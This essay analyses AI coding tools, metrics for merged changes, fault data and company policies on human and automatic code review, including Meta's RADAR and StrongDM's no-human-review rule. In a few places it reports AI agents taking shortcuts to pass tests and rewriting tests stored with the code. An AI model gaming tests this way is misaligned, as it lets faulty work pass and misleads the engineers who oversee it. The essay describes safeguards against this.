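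Neither side seriously disputes that engineers' changes and mistakes caused at least some of the outages. Amazon blamed a code deployment for the March 5 outage and user error for both incidents in which it acknowledged AI tools were involved.

A count of outages that involved AI would not show whether AI made outages more likely. Suppose half of all changes at Amazon involved AI and were as risky as the rest. On average, two of every four outages would involve AI, but by chance the number would be one or none about 31 percent of the time. Amazon's count of one is therefore weak evidence that AI-assisted changes are safe, just as a count of three would have been equally weak evidence that they are dangerous.

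The claim that the job cuts played a role rests on employees' accounts. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their units had to deal with more urgent incidents because of the cuts, but Amazon disputes this. The engineers can notice such an increase more easily than they can identify its cause. When a team shrinks, each remaining engineer handles more incidents even if the total stays the same.

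The job cuts also came too late to have started the problem. According to the earlier version of the briefing note, the incidents began in the third quarter of 2025, before the layoffs of October and January and before the Kiro memo. The layoffs may have made the problem worse by leaving fewer people to review changes and repair faults. The pressure that engineers described in May 2025 came early enough to have been a cause.

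## Whether more merged changes mean more finished work or more faults

Managers who reward merged changes assume that a team that merges more also finishes more work, and that the extra changes are about as sound as the earlier ones. Outages at a single company, such as Amazon, can't test either assumption, but data on thousands of developers come closer to testing them. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, treats merged pull requests per engineer as a measure of output volume rather than productivity. It also reports that Stripe, a payments company, merges over 1,300 pull requests each week that were written entirely by AI agents. Counting these merges is easier than measuring how much of the work Stripe's customers notice.

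### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to see how far the gains from AI tools carry through from writing code to releasing it. It counted output at successive stages: lines of code, commits, pull requests, projects and releases, which are numbered versions of a program packaged for use.

The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. The data on it come from people who subscribed to GitHub Copilot between June and December 2022. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code and Copilot's agent mode, edit files and run tests while the developer watches. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Copilot's coding agent, work alone on a task and return a pull request. Developers in the study adopted these agents between February and December 2025.

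The researchers paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as active on the same date a year earlier. Comparing adopters with non-adopters from the same year would have been unreliable, because many non-adopters may have used AI without leaving a public trace. The researchers then measured how much more each adopter's weekly output rose above its earlier average than the paired developer's did. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, after the first burst of experimenting.

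| Tool | Lines changed | Commits | Pull requests opened | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Interactive agents | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not estimated |

Developers using interactive agents changed 741 percent more lines of code but published only a fifth more releases. LeadDev wrongly attributes the increase in lines to autonomous agents. The paper has no release figure for autonomous agents, because they cannot publish releases. Its headline result, 180 percent more commits and 30 percent more releases, comes from adding up the estimates for different tools, although the autocomplete users of 2022 and the agent users of 2025 are separate groups.

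The gap between pull requests and releases is less certain than the table suggests. The release comparison includes only developers who had published a release shortly before adoption, so it covers roughly 14,000 adopters of agents, while the commit comparison covers 121,000. Results also differ by tool. Claude Code users published 29 percent more releases, while the estimates for Codex and Copilot's agent mode are close to zero and imprecise. The 20 percent increase in releases may also understate the growth in finished work, because a project that publishes on a fixed monthly schedule will show no gain even if each release contains more.

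The pull request figures count pull requests that developers opened, not ones that were merged. They are also averages of each developer's percentage gain, which give great weight to people who had been doing very little. With interactive agents, the most active quarter of developers, who probably most resemble full-time engineers, made 62 percent more commits, while the least active quarter made 217 percent more.

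Demirer and colleagues used Microsoft's confidential data on Copilot, and two of the three are paid research consultants for the company. However, their finding that most of the gain fades before release does little to promote Microsoft's tools.

### Why more code adds so little at the end

The paper explains the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review and design decisions. Suppose the previous stage produces *A* times as much as before, while human effort stays the same. Output at the next stage then grows by a factor of

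*G* = [*θ* × *A*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) / *σ*

Here *θ* is the weight of the incoming work and *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily extra code can make up for missing human effort. If *σ* is well above 1, extra code can compensate for a shortage of reviewers. If it is close to zero, code and reviewers are needed in nearly fixed proportions, like frames and wheels in a bicycle factory.

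The values that best fit the autocomplete results are *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which makes *ρ* equal to −3. Autocomplete users changed 3.28 times as many lines. From this, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files and, after four more stages, 1.09 times as many releases, close to the observed 1.51 and 1.10. With the same values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5 percent. Agents have raised releases by more than that, presumably because they also help with later stages such as preparing pull requests.

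Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized. It assumes that AI output is worth nothing until someone reviews it, so output can't grow faster than people can check it. At a real company, a developer can merge a change nobody has read, and it will reach customers and count toward a merge target. The model omits this case, which matters most for such a target, so it can explain why careful teams get stuck at review but not what happens when teams skip review.

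App store ratings are a rough measure of whether the extra software is useful. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79 to 86 percent. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have enough attention for them all. These figures are weak evidence about software that companies build for their own use or sell to other businesses.

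Better agents may narrow the gap. The developers in this study adopted tools that are now at least a year old, and in the Claude Code data, the gain in commits grew after a stronger model came out in late 2025.

### Completed tasks and requested changes

Chen and Stratton studied how much work companies finish, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. According to Jellyfish's summary of a preliminary paper on 100,000 engineers at 500 companies, coding got faster and quality did not seem to suffer, but the number of features shipped did not rise significantly.

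The saved time seems to have gone into more coding. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton sorted 17 million entries from a task-tracking system by type of work. Before AI, 54 percent of an engineer's monthly tasks were coding tasks that needed little knowledge of the company. Adopting AI raised that share by one percentage point. This small increase goes against the hope that AI would free engineers for planning and design.

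Companies may still be finishing more than before, because a real increase could be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Chen and Stratton also date adoption from the day a company starts using a business license for Copilot or Cursor, so a company counts as an adopter even if most of its engineers don't use the tool. That would make the measured effect smaller than the effect on people who use it. Their analysis of tasks covers interactive tools, not autonomous agents.

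A study of 718 firms found longer reviews, more comments and a larger share of changes that needed revision. More requests for revision are a sign that some reviewers are still checking, because they can seldom request changes without reading at least part of a pull request. Authors may also be submitting drafts they haven't read, when reading them could have removed some of the problems before a colleague spent time on them.

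Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), from another company that sells tracking software, takes this view. As teams used more AI, comments per pull request rose by 25 percent, and Faros calls the decline in quality "an authoring problem, not a review problem". But the report also counts 31 percent more pull requests merged without review by a person or an AI system. Long discussions of some changes can raise the average number of comments even when other changes go unread. The comment figures also include remarks by AI reviewers, which tend to be wordy, and larger pull requests give reviewers more to object to.

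More faults can reach customers even when reviewers request more changes. Suppose reviewers still catch half of all serious faults, but the share of drafts containing one rises from 10 to 20 percent. They then send back 10 percent of drafts instead of 5, but they also approve faulty code in 10 percent instead of 5, so the share of merged changes that are faulty doubles.

There is some evidence that drafts got worse. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports that CodeRabbit, the maker of an AI review tool, compared 320 pull requests written with AI and 150 written without it, and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-assisted ones. The sample is small, and CodeRabbit benefits from the result.

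### Faros and Jellyfish on faults

The two companies' data on faults seem to contradict each other. Faros reports that incidents (failures in live systems) per merged pull request rose 242.7 percent as teams went from low to high AI use. In Jellyfish's figures for July 2026, companies that use more AI revert only slightly more of their changes.

| | Faros | Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams, two years to March 2026 | 275,000 engineers at over 1,000 companies, July 2026 |
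| What it compares | The same teams in their quarters of lowest and highest AI use | Different companies, grouped by how many engineers use AI at least three days a week |
| Merged changes per developer | +16% | +67% in the group with the heaviest use |
| Measure of faults | Incidents per merged pull request | Share of pull requests reverted |
| Change in that measure | +243% | +4% to +8% |

Faros compares each team with itself, which removes permanent differences between teams. But teams usually use AI most in the final quarters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed over the two years, such as staff cuts, more customers or better logging of incidents. Faros also publishes only the measures that changed significantly with AI use, so readers can't tell which signs of quality stayed the same. Some of the published measures may rest on as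 few as six companies.

Jellyfish's comparison could instead hide some harm, because companies where most engineers use AI every few days may have had better tests or stronger engineers to begin with. The output figures also vary with the sample. In Jellyfish's April edition, the group with the heaviest AI use merged 99 percent more changes per engineer than the group with the lightest, but in July the difference was 67 percent.

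Faros's headline figure, a 243 percent rise in incidents per pull request, is also hard to reconcile with its other figures. Monthly incidents rose by 57.9 percent and merged pull requests per developer by 16.2 percent. If the number of developers stayed the same, incidents per pull request should have risen by only about 36 percent (1.579 / 1.162 = 1.36).

Faros does not explain the gap, but averaging teams' percentage changes can produce a similar one. Suppose two hypothetical teams each merge 100 changes a month and have two incidents. The first team drops to 20 merges and still has two incidents, so its incidents per merge rise by 400 percent. The second grows to 200 merges and four incidents, so its incidents per merge stay the same. The average rise is 200 percent. For the two teams combined, incidents per merge rise by only 36 percent, from four incidents in 200 merges to six in 220.

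Incidents per pull request rose by 36 percent in the Faros data, but this does not necessarily mean the code got worse. The average pull request grew by 51 percent, so incidents per changed line may have fallen. Faros has not yet adjusted for size. The total number of incidents, which is what customers experience, also rose.

Some descriptions of the figures make them sound worse than they are. The report describes incidents per pull request as a probability. A version of Faros's blog post, *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, corrects this, because one pull request can be linked to several incidents and not every incident comes from the latest merge. Faros also found that bugs per developer had risen 54 percent, compared with a 9 percent rise in its previous report. Osmani presents these increases as a defect rate that climbed from 9 to 54 percent.

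Jellyfish's figures show a small increase in the revert rate at companies with more AI use, but even a small increase can mean many more reverts when engineers merge more changes. In July, these companies' revert rates were 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points above the baseline. In Jellyfish's February edition, the difference was 0.04 to 0.07 points, or 7 to 11 percent, which implies a baseline of about 0.6 percent. If an engineer merges 67 percent more changes and colleagues revert a 4 to 8 percent larger share of them, the number of reverts per engineer rises by 74 to 80 percent, and someone has to deal with each revert.

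The two data sets may also describe different kinds of work. AI agents opened less than 1 percent of pull requests in the Faros data, but 48 percent of those at Jellyfish's top adopters in July. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the subject. Faros advises companies to track incidents and the time work spends at each stage, which is the kind of data its platform collects, and Jellyfish sells tools for spreading AI use.

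Both results could be correct, since developers can repair a fault without reverting the change that caused it. Together, they make it likely that total faults grow as merges grow, but they don't show whether the average change has become riskier. According to Block, its incidents per change to live products fell sharply during a year of growing AI use.

### What reverts, incidents and fixes miss

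Developers sometimes revert a change months after merging it, so dividing a month's reverts by that month's merges understates the revert rate when output is growing. Suppose developers always revert 1 percent of changes, two months after merging them, and merges grow by 10 percent a month. In a month with 121 merges, they revert one of the 100 changes merged two months earlier, so the dashboard shows 0.83 percent. The true rate could rise to 1.21 percent before the dashboard showed 1 percent.

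Easy changes lower the revert rate further. If a team merges 100 ordinary changes and reverts one, its revert rate is 1 percent. If an agent then adds 100 routine updates that nobody needs to undo, the rate falls to 0.5 percent, even though the ordinary changes are as risky as before. Uber's background agents mostly did such routine maintenance in their early work.

Reverts are also rare, so their monthly count varies by chance. A company that merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 0.6 percent of them will average six reverts a month, but it will have ten or more in about one month out of twelve. The flat revert rate at the company that doubled its merged changes comes from a much longer record, but growth and dilution could have affected it too.

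Incident counts reflect what a company notices and writes down. If it installs better alarms, it will log more incidents even if its software stays the same. In the online shop, the expired discount doesn't set off an alarm, because each loss looks like a successful sale.

A count of follow-up fixes would include repairs that a revert rate leaves out. In its work with OpenAI, Jellyfish found that bug fixes made up 9.5 percent of pull requests at companies with high AI use and 7.5 percent elsewhere, without a matching rise in reverts. The companies with high AI use may have had more bugs, or their engineers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old ones. Counting fixes will also make a team that searches hard for its own mistakes look worse than one that doesn't.

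Skipped review makes all of these measures less reliable, because people who haven't read the code are less likely to notice that it does the wrong thing. The number of faults a company records is roughly

*R* = *N* × *p* × (1 − *c*) × *d*

where *N* is the number of changes, *p* the share that contain a fault, *c* the share of those faults that people catch before merging, and *d* the share of the remaining faults that somebody later notices and traces to the change. Suppose a company merges 100 changes a month, ten of them start with a fault, and its reviewers catch half. Five faults get through, and if colleagues later trace half of those, the company records 2.5 a month. If everybody stops reading, all ten get through. Should the share that people trace also fall to a quarter, because nobody remembers what the code was meant to do, the company still records 2.5. Twice as many faults now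 reach customers, and the dashboard looks the same.

These numbers are invented. People usually notice a crash whether or not they have read the code, so the problem is mainly with faults that are easy to miss, such as wrong prices, missing permission checks or reports that leave out a few customers.

Some harm does not appear as faults. *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, found a short-term increase in development speed and a long-term increase in code complexity (cited in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, 2026). Complex code can work correctly, but developers need more time to understand and change it. A manager who looks only at the first few months would see the gain in speed but miss most of the added complexity. When developers later merge extra pull requests to simplify the code, those count toward a merge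 target just as the original changes did.

### How far a merge count can serve as a target

Chen and Stratton's preliminary paper found no significant increase in features shipped, while Demirer and colleagues found 20 percent more releases with interactive agents. Faros reported the largest increase, with teams completing 66 percent more "epics" per developer. An epic is a large piece of work that usually takes several weeks, so it is much closer to what customers pay for than a merged change is. Completed epics also rose more than merged changes did. But teams decide what counts as an epic and when it is done, and they can make epics smaller as easily as they can split pull requests.

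AI probably helps teams finish more work, but the number of merged changes doesn't show how much more. In one data set, pull requests grew about three times as much as releases, and in another, merges grew far less than epics. A company that doubles its merged changes might have doubled its useful work or added very little to it.

A year-on-year comparison of merge counts also doesn't show growth in the amount of code to read in each merge. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request at a group of companies grew from 44 to 72 lines between July 2025 and June 2026, an increase of 64 percent.

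Comparing engineers with each other is a worse way to measure AI's effect. Osmani cites GitClear data in which people who use AI every day produce about four times as much raw output as those who don't use it, but only about 12 percent more than they themselves produced a year earlier. His summary, four times the code for a tenth more value, combines two figures with different baselines. Much of the fourfold gap may exist because productive engineers adopt AI first, as they did at Uber. GitClear's Bill Harding says the same pattern explains part of the 12 percent too.

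Managers can still use merge counts to see whether work is moving, without rewarding anyone for them. If a team's merges suddenly drop, its reviewers may be overloaded or its tests may be broken, and a manager has good reason to ask. After a company introduces a new agent, a rise in merges is reasonable evidence that engineers are using it for real work.

When the number of merged changes affects pay or layoffs, also tracking reverts or incidents only partly corrects the target's flaws. Merges appear on the dashboard the same day, but their faults may take months to surface and may never be traced to the person who skipped the check. An engineer could therefore get good ratings for several quarters before anyone discovered the problems the unread changes had caused.

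## How companies reward, require or replace human review

A company that wants more checking can give reviewers credit for their work, forbid merging without a review, or let an AI system approve some changes so that people have time to review the rest. Newman and colleagues asked reviewers to pick the two most helpful of 14 measures, not counting AI review tools. The table shows nine of the measures.

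| Measure | Have used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own work before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Give reviewers more context on what the author intended | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require pull requests to be finished before review | 41% | 15% |
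| Block pull requests over a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Measure and prioritize code quality | 24% | 10% |
| Hold training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

The two most popular measures require more work from code authors, which isn't surprising in a survey of reviewers. Respondents seem to have chosen only among measures they had used or seen, so a rare measure could not score high overall. Among respondents familiar with authors being expected to review their own code, about two-thirds put that measure in their top two, compared with only about a third of those familiar with extra people or hours. Training sessions had the highest share, although few respondents had seen any. These figures reflect opinions, and Newman and colleagues warn that they did not test whether any measure improves review.

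### Credit and time for reviewers

Newman and colleagues recommend that companies make reviews visible to the team and cite them in performance evaluations. Time spent reviewing a colleague's code would then count toward a raise, as time spent merging code already does.

Reserving hours for review helps only if the company lowers the reviewer's own output target to match. A developer who must still merge three changes a week will use the reserved hours for that or make up the time in the evening. Developers may not want the hours either. DX's *What are code reviews even for* cites earlier research in which developers wanted to spend about 7 percent of their time on review. That is less than three hours of a 40-hour week, while the median developer Newman and colleagues surveyed spends six to ten hours.

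To give credit for review, a company has to measure it, and developers can game review counts as easily as merge counts. Suppose a team must review 90 of its 100 monthly changes. Spending 30 minutes on each takes 45 hours. Approving them without comment at one minute each takes an hour and a half and produces the same 90% review coverage. If the company also has a merge target, the easiest way to meet both is to merge and approve quickly.

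A target for written comments is only slightly harder to game, since a reviewer can ask for a clearer variable name without understanding the change. AI can also write the comments. Newman and colleagues asked 996 developers about their use of AI in review, and 23 percent had it post unedited comments automatically. Each of those comments could make a silent approval look like a substantive review. Rewarding fast reviews would make things worse, because reviewers can finish fastest by approving the change.

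Reading time is a better sign of review depth. According to *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, Meta records how long engineers spend looking at a colleague's changes in its review tool and uses this to recommend reviewers. Engineers gain little by faking the figure while it is used this way, but if it decided their bonuses, some would leave the review window open without reading.

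A manager could instead read a handful of each engineer's reviews before a performance evaluation to see whether the comments address real problems. This takes time and judgment, and it would not credit an engineer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong, but it is much harder to game than dashboard metrics.

### Sign-off rules and named reviewers

Meta (2022) wrote on its engineering blog that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception." Newman and colleagues cite guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system project, and OWASP, a software security organization, that still require human review of every pull request.

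A rule that requires approval gives the author a reason to seek it, but gives the reviewer no new reason to read the code and no extra time to do so. The lack of time matters most when the rule requires a senior engineer's approval.

A team of eight might merge 40 changes a week, with each developer reviewing five of them for half an hour each, or 2.5 hours in all. If the company then requires one of the team's two senior engineers to sign off on every AI-written change, and nearly all the changes are AI-written, each senior engineer has 20 changes to review, which would take ten hours. If each can spare only four hours, they have 12 minutes per change. If they insist on half an hour, they finish 16 of the 40 changes and the queue grows by 24 every week. With colleagues waiting and a release date approaching, they will probably approve some of those 24 without comment.

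The other six developers have each gained 2.5 hours a week, which they can use to send the senior engineers more code. They may also check that code less carefully, since a senior engineer has to approve it anyway. They get less practice reviewing, so the company trains fewer people who could later share the work.

No study appears to have measured these effects, but some companies do have a shortage of senior reviewers. Atlassian's *How we cut PR cycle time with AI code reviews* reports that its engineers waited 18 hours on average for a first comment, and attributes the wait to a growing volume of code and a fixed number of senior engineers. (Atlassian sells the AI reviewer that it credits with helping.) One slow approval can also hold up a whole series of changes. Google Cloud describes a team that split a large piece of work into pull requests that depended on each other. One waited for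 a reviewer in another time zone, and by the end of the week the team couldn't test the work as a whole.

A sign-off rule makes more sense for a small group of dangerous changes, as in the two-review rule Amazon reportedly introduced for its most important shopping systems. The best evidence for this approach comes from a randomized trial at Meta, in which Paraspatki and colleagues studied more than 15,000 changes that a risk model had placed in the riskiest 5 percent. For a random subset, the review tool added one named reviewer with relevant experience. If the author tried to merge without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, a warning appeared, which the author could bypass by giving a reason.

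Changes in the treated group drew more comments and went through more revisions. The share that ended below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56 percent, while reviewing time rose by only 0.45 percent. In a second trial, on over 5,000 risky changes, the tool chose reviewers based on their recent work with each change's files and author. These reviewers left about 10 percent more comments than those chosen by the older method.

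The trial assigned the extra reviewer at random, so it supports a causal claim, unlike nearly all other evidence on these policies. However, the risk score is a model's prediction, so a lower score doesn't prove that the reviewers prevented any incidents. The extra work also fell on only one change in twenty, and applying the same rule to every change would recreate the senior engineers' queue.

Naming one person also helps prevent two people from each leaving the check to the other. The software company Ona used to assign reviewers automatically, which Stark says "created noise nobody acted on". It switched to requiring authors to choose their own. An author in a hurry can choose the colleague who approves fastest, so a company that does this should watch who approves whose changes.

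Companies can require authors, rather than reviewers, to check the code, as in the self-review that ranked first in the survey. One interviewee wanted authors to have to review "the code the robot wrote" before asking a colleague to look at it. Such a rule is hard to enforce because an author can tick a box without reading anything. An engineering manager in the study asks the whole team to run an AI reviewer before opening a pull request, then runs the same check again. The second run catches authors who skipped the tool, but not those who ran it and had an agent fix whatever it found.

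### Meta's automatic approval of low-risk changes

By 2026, Meta no longer had a person look at every change. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer per month rose 51 percent in a year, and the number of lines in each change that people merged rose 106 percent. Agents accounted for over 80 percent of the growth in changes. If both increases apply to the same work, each developer was submitting about three times as much code as a year earlier (1.51 × 2.06 = 3.1). The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

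Meta's response was RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which approves some changes automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. It first sorts changes by origin. When a fixed program makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, Meta vets the program once instead of each edit. When an in-house agent writes the change, previous changes made under the agent's instructions for that kind of task must have caused no production incidents and few reverts in the past 60 days.

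A model that predicts production incidents then gives the change a risk score. An agent's change can qualify if it falls in the safest half of all changes, or the safest fifth if Meta has not yet cleared that type of task. The default limit for changes by human authors is the safest 5 percent. A language model also reads the code and approves it only if every edit belongs to a safe category and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Agents' changes merge after a delay, during which a person can still reject them.

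The fault in the online shop would be a good test of this system. Adams and colleagues list test updates among the typically safe edits, so the changed expected price might look harmless alone. But the same pull request also changes the pricing function, and the AI reviewer has to judge whether that functional change is correct. Meta seems aware of the danger. It bars sets of agent instructions with "test" in their names from automatic merging, so that agents don't alter tests without human oversight.

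RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. Adams and colleagues report that these changes had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. When Meta widened the limit from the safest quarter of changes to the safest half, the researchers saw no decline in safety, but did not test this statistically.

Much of the gap must come from selecting safe changes. In the paper's illustration of the risk model, flagging 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. Flagged changes would then cause incidents at six times the average rate, and unflagged changes at about 0.44 times the average (0.40 / 0.90). The unflagged changes would look over 13 times safer than the flagged ones even without any human or AI review. RADAR's other rules, such as excluding code that affects financial reporting, widen the gap further.

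The paper may also understate the revert rate, because it counts reverts out of all the changes RADAR reviewed, and RADAR merged only 62 percent of them. If the rest never merged, the revert rate per merged change would be a little over half the normal rate instead of a third. It would be closer to a third if people approved and merged most of the rest.

The figures still show that Meta can merge hundreds of thousands of changes this way without a wave of incidents, which was far from obvious in advance. They don't show whether people would have caught more faults in the same changes, and Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes were not assigned at random. To find out, Meta could also send a random sample of the changes RADAR approves to human reviewers and count the serious faults they find.

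RADAR also made merging faster. The paper puts the reduction in the median time to close a change at "over 330%", which is impossible. DX interprets this as 3.3 times faster, or a reduction of about 70 percent.

The approach has since spread to open source. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (November 2026) reported that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, now lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from its maintainers.

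### What other companies report

Several smaller companies have published accounts of automatic approval. At Vercel, which hosts websites, an agent merges 58 percent of the pull requests in one large repository without a human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9 hours, according to Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026), in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that the share is over 19 percent across two main codebases. Both companies are describing their own results, which they are proud of, and a company whose experiment failed is less likely to write about it.

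Duolingo, the language-learning company, automatically approves 10 percent of its pull requests based on a risk score. In *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, Deitke (2026) reports that merge times fell from 18 hours to 12 with no increase in defects. Automatic approval alone can hardly explain this drop, because instantly merging 10 percent of pull requests with ordinary waits would reduce the average only to 16.2 hours. The rest of the improvement may come from shorter queues for the other pull requests, or from the training Duolingo gave over 300 engineers. The abstract for the talk, given at QCon London, presents that training as the foundation for automatic approval.

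The fullest account comes from Assembled, a customer-support software company. Wang (2026) reports in *Code review bottlenecks* that after engineers adopted agents, they opened many more pull requests but merged only slightly more. The median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. Assembled then had two AI systems review each pull request separately, while a third applied the company's approval policy. The policy excludes changes of 1,000 lines or more and anything that touches billing, permissions or authentication, and it requires evidence that the change works.

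Within three weeks of the full launch at Assembled, automatic approvals made up 43 percent of merges, and engineers were merging 2.4 times as many pull requests as before they had agents. If both figures describe the same period, people were still approving about 1.37 times as many pull requests as before (0.57 × 2.4), so automatic approval absorbed only part of the growth.

Reverts stayed at 0.8 percent of pull requests, and 27 percent fewer bugs were reported per week than before. Wang considers the period too short to be conclusive, since customers often report bugs late.

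Wang reports that engineers soon learned what the policy rewarded and shaped their pull requests to fit it. Most of this was useful, such as writing better descriptions, adding screenshots as evidence and splitting large changes into smaller ones. But Wang warns that if a policy is too loose, people will send work through it to avoid close review. To guard against this, Assembled tracks each engineer's approval rate and talks to the heaviest users about how they use the system.

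Authors could get around some of these policies by splitting a risky redesign into five small changes that each look routine. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, an account from the marketing-software company Customer.io, describes a rule that rates each change by its riskiest part. The rule stops authors from hiding a dangerous edit among harmless ones, but it might not catch a danger that appears only when several changes are combined.

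### StrongDM's rule against human review

StrongDM, a maker of security software, has gone furthest, with rules for its AI team that "Code must not be reviewed by humans" and that humans must not write it. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) explains how the team tries to work without human coding or review. Willison (2026), a developer who had seen a demonstration, compares this to the writer Dan Shapiro's "Dark Factory", in which nobody looks at the agents' code.

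As at the shop, the agents McCarthy's team used took shortcuts to pass tests, and an agent can rewrite any test stored alongside the code. The team therefore writes "scenarios" that describe what users should be able to do, and often keeps them outside the code. Agents try the program many times, and a language model estimates how often the result would satisfy the user. The team also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs so that it can run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing the real services.

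In the shop, a scenario might have a customer enter the expired code in June and expect to pay $100. If the agent could rewrite the test but not the scenario, running the scenario would probably still reveal the fault. This is a better defense than a hurried reviewer who sees that all the tests pass. But it works only if somebody thought of the expired code, whereas a person who reads the changes can notice a problem nobody anticipated.

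McCarthy gives no figures on faults or incidents, so readers cannot tell how well the method works. McCarthy also suggests that a team has room for improvement if it spends less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer. That threshold is a usage target like those Amazon and Meta abandoned.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's approach reverses the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. When a reviewer approves a faulty change, the company can ask them what they saw and why they accepted it. StrongDM's nearest equivalent to that reviewer is whoever wrote the scenarios, who never saw the code.

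### Scarce attention and lost understanding

The case for automatic approval is that human attention is limited and some changes don't need it. Suppose a team has 20 hours a week to review 100 changes, or 12 minutes for each. If an AI system approves the 40 safest, people have 20 minutes for each of the other 60. Consistent with this, Assembled's engineers merged 3.5 times as many large pull requests as before, although the AI system generally did not approve those. Wang attributes the increase to reviewers concentrating better once small changes stopped interrupting them.

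The gain lasts only as long as the company lets reviewers keep the time they save. If the number of changes grows by two-thirds, people again have 100 to review and 12 minutes for each. A manager who raises the merge target or cuts staff because review has become easier will bring back the old problem, and 40 percent of the changes will now go unread.

AI tools that only assist human reviewers may save less time than their users think. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68 percent said AI had made their reviews faster and 11 percent said it had made them slower. But none of the four measures of AI use in review was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People sometimes turn to the tools because they already have a long queue. One interviewee built a review agent after realizing that reviews could fill eight hours a day. AI reviewers also add comments that people have to read, and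 53 percent of respondents found these too long or complex at least half the time.

This finding doesn't count strongly against systems such as RADAR, because most of the AI use in the survey helped a person review a change, whereas RADAR removes the change from that person's queue. The finding does suggest that a company can't fix an overloaded team by adding an AI reviewer and still expecting people to read everything. Orosz also passes on complaints from developers that colleagues now approve a change if the AI reviewer has no real comments. Where this happens, the company in effect has automatic approval, but without a risk score to keep dangerous changes out.

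DX counters that even faultless automatic review leaves people knowing less about their own product. It cites a Microsoft study in which only 14 percent of review comments concerned defects. DX argues that each automatic approval is reasonable on its own, but that together they can remove one of the main ways a team learns how its system works. Dashboards don't show this loss, so the team notices it only during an outage, when nobody remembers why the code works as it does. DX sells tools for measuring developers' work, so it has an interest in telling companies to measure more than speed.

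The evidence for this loss is mixed. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 percent said that reviews now feel less like a chance to mentor, and 19 percent disagreed. Forty-three percent agreed that review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase, and 38 percent disagreed. Adams and colleagues consider the trade-off favorable at Meta so far, because the changes RADAR approves differ from those that people usually review, but they expect this could change as automation expands.

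Their argument is strongest for mechanical edits, since reviewers learn little from repeated removals of unused code. It is weaker for small bug fixes, which are often the first changes a new engineer can review with confidence. If AI systems approve all of those, new engineers will have to start with large and risky changes, where their reviews are least useful. A company could avoid this by sending them some of the AI-approved changes after the merge, when no author is waiting for approval. It would still need to reserve time for this reading, because an engineer with a merge target has even less reason to read a change that has already merged.
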